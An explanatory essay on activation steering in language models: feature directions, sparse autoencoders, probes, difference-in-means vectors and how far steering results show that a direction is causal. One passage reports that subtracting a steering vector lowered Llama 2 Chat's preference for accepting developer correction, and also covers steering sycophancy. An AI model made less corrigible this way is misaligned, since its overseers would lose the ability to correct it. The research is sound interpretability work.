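# Steering tests of feature directions in language models and the difference-in-means baseline

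## Directions in a model's activations and how they are steered

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. While it computes the next word, it holds long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, look for directions in the space of activations that stand for concepts such as truth, positive sentiment or weddings. They often test such a feature direction by steering, which means pushing the activations along the direction while the model runs and checking whether the text changes in the way they would expect from the concept. The test is easy to run, but people disagree about what it shows, partly because the difference between two averages, which takes very little computation, can steer as well as directions found through long, compute-heavy training.

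### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a result from the vector and adds it back, so each token has a single running vector that passes through the whole stack. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

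Information flows only forward along the text, so the activation at a token reflects only the text up to that token. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so anything added at one layer is available to all later layers. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. In steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the stream, and later layers can read it in the same way.

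### The linear representation hypothesis

In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a small language model, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector represented gender. The general form of this idea, that networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space, is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current use of the phrase to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and counts two new papers that used it that year and 447 in 2025.

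Two working assumptions do most of the work. Chris Olah set them out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of research notes from the company that develops the Claude models. The first is that features combine by addition, and the second is that the intensity of a feature is length along its direction. Together they give

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + …

where h is the activation, each v is the direction of one concept and each x is how strongly that concept is present. If weddings have strength 5 in some text and sadness has strength 1, then adding three more units of the wedding direction should produce the activation of a text that is more about weddings and exactly as sad. Steering takes this for granted.

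Olah separates these two assumptions from the stronger claim that every feature is one-dimensional. For instance, models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. Scaling can also fail. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that some directions may code a value, such as the cosine of an angle, so moving further along them gives a different value, possibly an impossible one, rather than more of the same thing.

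The hypothesis has never had one agreed statement, and the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls it "widely believed folk wisdom". Park and colleagues distinguished three versions, which Lee and colleagues set side by side: pairs of words that differ only in the concept share a subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. The third version is the claim that steering can work. Park and colleagues proved that the three can be unified, but only for the last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle of the network.

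According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It can do this if the directions for those concepts are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another. As a result, pushing an activation along one direction also moves it slightly along others.

### Where candidate directions come from

Finding a concept's direction takes the least compute with a contrast set, a collection of examples with and without the concept. Subtracting the mean activation on examples without the concept from the mean on examples with it gives the difference-in-means direction, which requires no training.

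A linear probe is a classifier trained on the same labelled examples. It computes the dot product w·h of a weight vector w and an activation h, then converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels, and w is then a candidate direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

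Both methods depend on choosing the right concept to label. The standard cautionary example comes from Nanda and colleagues, who studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the information linearly, but in terms of whose piece it was rather than its color.

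Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid that guess, since they train without labels. An SAE is a two-layer network that takes in an activation and tries to rebuild it from a few entries of a large dictionary. The first layer, the encoder, gives each dictionary feature i a value

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

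ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the size of the feature values, which drives most values to zero on any given token. Each learned feature thus has two vectors. The encoder vector eᵢ determines when the feature is active, so researchers use it for detection, that is, for telling whether a concept is present in a text. The decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation, and it serves as the feature direction for steering. (Whether these are rows or columns of the weight matrices depends on the paper.)

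In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial Anthropic model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

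Training produces unlabelled vectors, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and have another language model write a description of the feature. This label can mislead because it summarises only the feature's strongest cases. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active mostly on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

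Experimenters can also find a direction by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train the models themselves. They freeze the model, add a vector v to its activations, and adjust v until the model gives high probability to texts that express the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and detection methods, tests one such vector and introduces another, ReFT-r1, which is trained jointly for detection and steering. Because these vectors are trained to steer, successful steering is weaker evidence that the model was already using the direction for the concept.

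### Three steering operations

The simplest operation is addition. With h for the activation, v for the direction and α for the steering strength, it is

h′ = h + αv

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The component of h along v is the dot product v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 5 adds 5v = (3, 4) to h, which gives (5, 5) and raises the component along v from 2 to 7. The part of h at right angles to v does not change. A negative α lowers the component along v.

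Clamping an SAE feature means fixing its value at a chosen number c and leaving the other features' values unchanged. The SAE's rebuilt activation ĥ doesn't exactly match h, so Templeton and colleagues save the error h − ĥ, change the feature's value, rebuild the activation, and add the error back. Suppose an SAE with no bias rebuilds the same h = (2, 1) from two features, each with value 1, whose decoder vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The rebuilt activation is (1.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2). Clamping the first feature to 6 changes the rebuilt activation to (3.6, 4.8) + (1, 0) = (4.6, 4.8), and adding the error gives (5, 5).

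This is the same point that addition reached, and not by coincidence. Everything except the clamped feature cancels, which leaves

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

So clamping is addition with a strength that varies from token to token. The strength is 5 in this example and would be 6 on a token where the feature was inactive.

The third operation removes a direction. For a v of length 1,

h′ = h − (v·h)v

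In the example, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. Clamping a feature to zero is a weaker intervention. Here it would subtract only 1 × (0.6, 0.8), because the encoder gave the feature an activation of 1, half the actual component along v. The result, (1.4, 0.2), would still have a component of 1 along v.

None of the formulas specifies which layer to use, which tokens to change or how strongly to steer, and the results are sensitive to strength. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features above their maximum on the SAE's training data to get interesting results. At around 100 times that maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

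### From control to evidence

Steering began as a way to control models. Researchers had long shifted image generators along a "smile" direction, and the first attempts with language models, around 2020 to 2022, used gradient descent to search for a suitable vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, computed the vector without gradient descent. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at a chosen layer, multiplies the result by a coefficient and adds it in while the model processes a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about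 2% to more than 90%.

They offered this as an alternative to prompting and further training. On OPT, an open model from Meta, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one matching a behaviour and the other matching its opposite. They took the mean difference in activations at the answer letter and added it at every position after the user's prompt. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction by the developers) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and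 0.45 with it subtracted. The method worked less well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Templeton and colleagues used steering for a different purpose, to check whether SAE features had a function in the model. They had millions of features, labeled from the texts where each was active, and they noted that a feature could respond reliably to something and still have no function. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* showed a wider public the same effect within days. A feature for errors in code is a better example because steering it worked in both directions. Turning it up on correct code made the model invent an error message, and turning it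 down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

Templeton and colleagues called such results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match how the model uses the features, and wrote that they cared more about this causal effect than about steering well for its own sake. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the inference. One unit responds to mentions and pictures of the bridge, and amplifying it makes Claude talk obsessively about the bridge, so researchers hypothesise that the direction corresponds to the concept.

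They also compared feature steering with difference-in-means on seven concepts where feature steering had worked, building each difference-in-means direction from the one or two examples that had been enough to find the feature. The difference-in-means direction steered about as well as the SAE feature for two concepts, but only the feature gave useful results for the other five. They tuned the steering strengths by hand and judged the outputs by eye, and they expected that difference-in-means might do as well or better with more examples.

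## What a steering experiment can show about a direction

Researchers who call a direction "causal" may mean that adding it is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), that removing it abolishes the behaviour (necessity), or that it carries the effect that a change in the input has on the output (mediation). A direction can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature tests only sufficiency.

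### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. An event E depends causally on an event C if E would happen if C did, and would not happen if C did not. Adding a direction tests the first condition, and removing it tests the second. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) likewise pairs adding a direction with sufficiency and removing it with necessity.

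An effect from adding a direction doesn't imply an effect from removing it, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why with two toy circuits. If a model needs both A and B to produce an output, removing A breaks the output, but adding A to a text that lacks B does nothing. If either A or B is enough, adding A works, but removing A changes nothing as long as B is present. Real models contain circuits of this second kind, in which some attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer) contribute to a task only when an experimenter disables the heads that usually perform it. In one study, these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Removing an important direction can therefore have only a small effect.

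A test for mediation needs two inputs. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea of mediation from statistics. In a standard example there, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin has its own effect on the illness. The part of the drug's effect that runs through the aspirin is the indirect effect. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug and an internal quantity corresponds to the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their example assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They measured how much of this change runs through one neuron by leaving "nurse" in the text and setting the neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man".

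Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where m is some measure of the output on text x, z₁ is the internal quantity's own value on that text, z₂ is its value on the other text, and "do" means that the experimenter sets it. For a direction v of length 1, the quantity is the component v·h. If h* is the activation on the other text, the operation is

h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h)v

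This is directional patching. With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) as before, the component is 2. If the other text has a component of −1, patching gives (2, 1) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, −1.4). The arithmetic is the same as in addition, but the model's own activations fix the strength, so the component never takes a value that the model doesn't reach by itself. (Its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unnatural.)

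A linear probe tests none of the three claims, because probing doesn't change the model's computation. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but Vig and colleagues point out that it may be there by coincidence. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, after telling the model to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features by how well each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped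 1%. Because detection and causal effect can differ, AxBench scores detection and steering separately, and Wu and colleagues treat only steering as a measure of causal efficacy.

### The argument from steering to feature quality

To conclude from a steering result that v is the model's feature for a concept, one needs more than the result. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Steering along v changes the behaviour as predicted.
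2. A comparable push along another direction would not.
3. It is v, and not some different direction, that carries the effect.
4. The model uses v when nobody is steering it.
5. The measured behaviour is the concept.

Therefore v is the model's feature for the concept.

A successful steering run establishes premise 1. That is enough for someone who only wants to control the model and can accept the side effects, but steering can work even when any of the other premises is false.

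Premise 2 fails when the model responds to many pushes in the same way. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. They scored each push on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a correct prompt at the steered layer and every later one. In Qwen, the vector for turning present-tense verbs into past tense scored 0.54, but three other non-random vectors of the same length scored 0.61 to 0.67, including one built for a different task. A random vector scored 0.18, so comparing only with that vector would have made the effect seem specific to the tested vector. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, while none of the alternatives exceeded 0.09.

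Premise 3 can be false even if adding random vectors never changes the behaviour. Suppose the output depends only on a direction u, and v has a dot product of 0.6 with it. Adding 5v then moves the activation 3 units along u, and the behaviour changes as predicted, though the rest of v has no effect. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to u, so adding it has little effect and doesn't show that the output depends on u rather than v.

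Shih and colleagues' experiments also cast doubt on premise 4. Their vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on a correct prompt and on a scrambled one. When they shrank the vectors to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.017. Copying in the correct prompt's whole activation at the same layer also did almost nothing. They tested only one layer per model and only the last token of the prompt, so the model may still use the direction elsewhere. But the success of steering with the long vectors is no evidence that it does.

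Premise 5 fails when the direction controls something that only correlates with the concept in the test. Shih and colleagues kept a task fixed and changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect still favored the old ones, so the vector was partly promoting particular words rather than the right answer. The truth experiment by Tiwari and colleagues has the same problem, because its "truth" direction looks more like a tendency to answer "True". Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and it did not make the model more accurate.

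### The sentiment direction

An older study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), tried addition, removal and patching on the same concept, sentiment. It used GPT-2 and Pythia, families of open models that are small by current standards. The researchers filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and computed a sentiment direction in five ways, including difference-in-means, a linear probe and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it shifts the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, every pair of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The researchers interpreted the five as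 noisy approximations of a single direction.

The patching test paired positive texts with negative ones and swapped only the component along the direction, at one layer. It used Pythia-1.4b, with template sentences and 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews. The review phrases were not used to compute the directions. The table gives the share of answers that flipped at the best layer.

| Direction | Template sentences | Real reviews |
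|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage because it was trained to optimise the same effect that the test measures, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. Still, it flipped three times as many real reviews as difference-in-means. The five directions are similar enough that each supports premise 1, but they are not interchangeable, and the experiment does not settle premise 3.

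In the smallest GPT-2 model, the researchers identified nine attention heads that contribute most to the answers on the template sentences. Swapping the whole activations within this circuit, at the adjective and the verb, flipped 97% of answers, while swapping only the sentiment component flipped 58.3%. The direction therefore mediates much of the effect, but not all of it.

The removal test used a different model, Pythia-2.8b, and reviews that it classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. The gap between its scores for "positive" and "negative" shrank by 71%, while removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. Removing the DAS direction only at commas cut accuracy by 18%, which suggests that the model collects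 the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark after it. These results are good evidence for premise 4 because they show that the unsteered model relies on information along the direction, even at commas, where one would not expect to find sentiment.

Tigges and colleagues also steered by addition. Starting from an enthusiastic review, they added increasingly large negative multiples of the direction, and the continuations became steadily more negative while staying mostly coherent. They were wary of this result because addition can push activations outside their normal range, and they trusted it mainly because it was consistent with their patching results.

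Premise 5 is harder to settle here. The paper raises the question of whether its direction is a universal sentiment direction or only the main component shared by several more specific ones. It also reports a direction for emotionally charged words, whether positive or negative. If x is that direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment. One could instead start with the positive and negative directions and derive x and y from them, and the experiments give no reason to prefer either description.

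### Language directions in seven models

Output language takes less judgement to measure than sentiment, because one can count the Chinese characters in a text. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used such counts to test directions for output language in seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite families. The models had roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the tests generated about 1.32 million texts. The directions came from the activations at the last token of 10,000 to 20,000 translated sentence pairs. At each layer, Srivastav computed the 150 orthogonal directions along which these activations varied most and kept the one that best separated the two languages.

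With d for this direction and Δ for the average distance between the two languages along it, the steering operation was

h′ = h + αΔd

so a strength of α = 1 moves an activation by the natural gap between the languages. For removal, Srivastav set the component along d to its average over both languages instead of zero.

The clearest results come from the smallest Qwen model, at layer 18 of 24. On English prompts, steering toward Chinese with α = 5 produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, while adding a random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. On Chinese prompts, the output was 89.0% Chinese characters without steering, 0.1% with steering toward English, and 86.6% with a random vector. All four larger models that Srivastav tested at every layer switched languages completely, both from English to Chinese and from Chinese to English, for at least one combination of layer and strength.

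Some of these pushes were moderate. On Spanish prompts, α = 1 at layer 20 was enough to switch the smallest Qwen model entirely to Chinese. This is much better evidence that the model might use the direction when it isn't being steered than results from vectors 26 or 77 times the natural difference, although Srivastav repeated the push at every generated token.

On Chinese prompts, removing the direction at an early or middle layer barely reduced the share of Chinese output, but removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 17.6%. Srivastav does not take this drop as proof that the model needs the direction to produce Chinese, because the model may fall back on English when its activations are disturbed. The weak results at earlier layers are also ambiguous, since later layers can write the language back into the residual stream. Preventing this requires removing the direction at every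 layer, as Tigges and colleagues did.

The idea of a fallback also affects how to interpret the steering results. In all eight comparisons that involved English, steering toward English worked in a larger share of runs than steering away from it. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering toward English worked in 82.5% of runs and steering away from it worked in 6.6%. Steering between Chinese and Spanish showed no such consistent preference. In some of the larger Qwen models, random pushes also caused substantial drift toward English. A switch from Chinese to English is therefore weaker support for premise 2 than a switch from English to Chinese, which a model is unlikely to make just because it has been disturbed.

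Srivastav also compared the language direction with a difference-in-means direction at matched steering strengths. Toward Chinese, the language direction succeeded 24.5% of the time and difference-in-means 11.2%. Toward English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. Difference-in-means still changed the language, though less often, so here too success doesn't identify a unique direction. As for premise 5, a count of Chinese characters doesn't measure whether the text is still any good. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering toward Chinese lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, largely because some outputs had no valid final answer. With strong steering, every output was in Chinese and none had a valid answer.

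### Dose-response curves and reversed signs

A single success at one well-chosen strength is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept, because a hard enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output. Testing a range of positive and negative strengths α and plotting the behaviour against them gives a dose-response curve, which is more informative. If the direction represents the concept, the behaviour should rise steadily with α and fall below its normal level when α is negative. If only the size of the disturbance matters, α and −α should have the same effect and the curve should be U-shaped.

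Jalal-Kamali (2026) obtained a curve of the first kind with a difference-in-means direction in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering when a request is mildly at odds with its training, such as a request to write a message with an unkind premise. Jalal-Kamali computed the direction from 50 such requests and steered the model on 50 others, at layer 40 of 80.

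| Steering strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Because the unsteered rate is 40%, steering can raise or lower it on the same prompts. The language experiments did not allow this, since an English answer cannot become more English. The text stayed fluent at both ends of the steering range, even though a push of 12 is about as long as a typical activation at that layer. Removing the direction at all 80 layers cut the clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23. Jalal-Kamali used the random comparison only for removal, so the argument that the added direction is special depends on the shape of the curve.

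That shape is worth less at small strengths than it may seem. For a small push, the change in any smooth measure m of the output is roughly

m(h + αv) − m(h) ≈ α(g·v)

where g is the gradient, the direction in which m increases fastest. Reversing α reverses the change for every v that isn't at right angles to g, whether or not v has anything to do with the concept. A reversed sign becomes informative when it persists over a wide range of strengths, and when the effect is much larger than that of other directions.

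*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares steering along a feature direction with steering along random directions of matched size. The feature direction concerns whether a model bases its answers on a text it has been given. Steering along it raised the score from 0.467 to 0.584 at α = 30 and to 0.562 at α = 40, while the score with random directions stayed flat at 0.453.

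Most curves bend back like this when the steering is strong enough to damage the text, so researchers have to decide which points to count. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth, reports a sweep over ten strengths, up to 1.37 times the length of a typical activation in each direction. One curve looked orderly except for a drop at the largest positive strength, which could easily be the result of such damage. With that point included, the curve failed the study's criteria for an ordered response. Another direction hardly affected either of the study's two models, with changes of at most 0.041, and its small response in Qwen was U-shaped.

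## How the difference-in-means direction is computed and why it steers

Jalal-Kamali's direction for clarifying questions and one of the five sentiment directions were both differences between two averages. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the mean activations with and without the concept, the difference-in-means direction is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The formula doesn't specify which examples to use, which token and layer to take activations from, or how to scale the resulting vector. These choices differ between papers and affect what v represents.

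### From a contrast set to a vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied Contrastive Activation Addition, Panickssery and colleagues' method, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat using 36 sets of two-choice questions. One question, which tests for a preference for quick, small rewards, offers the model ten dollars now or a hundred dollars after a week. The positive example ends in the letter of the ten-dollar answer, and the negative example ends in the other letter. Braun recorded the activations at the answer letter in each example after layer 13 of 32. The average difference between the positive and negative activations over 250 questions is v, a list of 4,096 numbers.

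How the positive and negative examples are paired doesn't change the direction, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing is still useful because it puts the same questions on both sides, so whatever the activations contain about dollars and weeks contributes equally to both means and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The supervision is a choice of concept and one yes-or-no label per example. Computing the direction takes 500 runs of the model up to layer 13 and some arithmetic, with no gradients. To see how many pairs are needed, Braun compared vectors from random subsets with the vector from 500 pairs. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write the positive examples for AxBench. They put the cost at less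 than $0.00006 per example, which is less than a cent for the 144 examples for one concept.

Papers differ in which tokens' activations they use. Braun uses the activation at the answer letter. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts, built from one template, and takes the activation at the last token of each prompt. Wu and colleagues average over every token of every example, which gives long texts more weight than short ones. Some papers use the name "difference of means" for methods that don't average, such as subtracting one prompt's activation from another's.

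The length of v is also a choice. If v keeps its original length, a steering strength of 1 moves the average activation of the negative examples exactly onto that of the positive ones. Wu and colleagues rescale v to length 1, which makes it comparable with SAE features, but a strength of 1 then no longer corresponds to the distance between the two averages. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* also rescales v, and expresses the steering strength relative to the average length of an activation at that layer.

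The last step is to choose the layer and token position that v comes from. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common method, which is to compute a candidate vector for each layer and position and then choose one, often the one with the strongest or clearest effect. With 32 layers and five positions, there are 160 candidates. So although v needs no training, a published v may be the best of many, and only prompts that weren't used to choose it give a fair measure of its effect.

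### Why a linear probe points elsewhere

A linear probe trained on the same labels usually gives a different direction. Suppose that the examples in each class scatter around their mean in the same way, with a covariance matrix Σ. (Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how much pairs of coordinates vary together.) If the scatter is Gaussian, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities is w·h plus a constant, where

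w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

No linear classifier can do better than this w. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) proves that, under these assumptions and given unlimited data, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds the same direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how far apart v and w can be. Let

μ₊ − μ₋ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, but the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. The inverse of Σ is [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]], so w = (5.56, −4.44), which is about 39 degrees from v.

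The probe puts a large weight on the second coordinate because that coordinate measures the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first leaves the gap between the class means at 2 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, so the means are 3.33 standard deviations apart instead of 2. With the threshold halfway between the means, the probe direction w classifies about 95% of examples correctly, and the difference-in-means direction v about 84%.

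For steering, the order is reversed, and v works better than w. If the class means are (1, 0) for positive examples and (−1, 0) for negative ones, adding v to the average negative example gives the average positive example. A push of the same length along w from the same starting point gives (0.56, −1.25). This lowers the second coordinate by 1.25, although its average is the same in both classes. Positive examples with a first coordinate of 0.56 have an average second coordinate of −0.35, so the push along w ends where there are few examples.

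In a real model, w is also harder to estimate than v. With 4,096 dimensions, v requires 4,096 differences between averages, while Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from a few hundred examples. Braun compared the two kinds of direction on 500 positive and 500 negative activations per dataset. On datasets where steering worked poorly, the classes overlapped along v, but a linear discriminant, which uses the formula for w, separated them completely. That separation means little because Braun measured it on the same activations used to fit the discriminant, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any thousand points, whatever their labels.

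### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with brain recordings. Many trained a classifier to distinguish two mental states and took large weights as a sign that the corresponding brain region was involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed why this can go wrong. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first. Both channels therefore get weights of equal size, although the second contains none of the signal, and a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

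Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how the data arise from a signal of strength s:

h = s·a + noise

The vector a is called the pattern. A backward model recovers the signal from the data, as w·h ≈ s, and w is called the filter. With two classes, the pattern is the difference between the class means, and the best linear classifier is a filter. A filter must both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, so its individual weights don't reveal where the signal is.

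Steering by addition amounts to raising s in the forward model, which is a good reason to steer along the pattern. Haufe and colleagues also prove that multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data recovers the corresponding pattern. In the example above, Σ(5.56, −4.44) = (2, 0), which is v again. (They use the covariance of all the data rather than that within each class, but the direction comes out the same.)

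*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies this distinction to the choice between a probe and a difference of means. It varies a single parameter to move the direction from the filter to the pattern and beyond. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds are a misleading clue to the kind of bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved toward the pattern.

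The pattern describes how activations differ but doesn't show how later layers use them. If the toy model's later layers computed w·h, a push along w would change that value by 7.1 per unit of length, compared with 5.6 for a push along v. Any argument for v therefore has to account for the experimenter not knowing what the later layers compute.

### Belrose's worst-case result

In 2023 Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that v is in one sense the safest choice. Suppose the model has its own version of the concept and computes it from the activation as

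η(h) = r·h + b

where the experimenter knows neither r nor b. The model's version may differ from the labels, for instance because the people who labelled statements as true shared some misconceptions. Belrose assumes only that η predicts the labels better than the best constant guess does. The measure of error, or loss, must be convex, must not rise when η goes up on a positive example, and must not rise when η goes down on a negative one. The usual losses for training classifiers meet these conditions.

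It follows that r·v is positive. Suppose instead that it were zero or negative. Then the average η on positive examples would be no higher than the average on negative ones. Replacing each example's η with the average for its class cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because this never lowers η on positive examples or raises it on negative ones. Every example now has the same η, so the original η was no better than a constant guess, which contradicts the assumption.

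Adding αv to an activation changes η by α(r·v), so it always raises η when α is positive. No other direction is guaranteed to do this. If u is not parallel to v, one can take an r with r·v > 0 and add a large component perpendicular to v that makes r·u negative. Belrose shows that, with suitable scaling, such an r still satisfies the assumption. In the toy example, r = (1, 2) works. A push of length 2 along v raises r·h by 2, while a push of the same length along the probe's direction lowers it by 0.94.

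A follow-up post from EleutherAI derives a similar result for removing a concept. In the toy example, removing the component along v gives both classes the same mean, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Removing the component along w instead leaves the means about 0.9 standard deviations apart.

Worst-case optimality guarantees only the sign of the change in η. The change can be tiny, because r can be almost at right angles to v. If the experimenter knew r, pushing along r itself would be more efficient. The proof also assumes that the model uses the activation linearly, but the layers above the steered one are nonlinear.

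The result covers every linear quantity that predicts the labels better than a constant guess. This makes v robust to bad labels but also unspecific, which complicates using steering as evidence. For example, if the positive examples happen to be longer than the negative ones, the result covers a direction for text length, and adding v will also raise the model's estimate of length.

### The truth experiments of Marks and Tegmark

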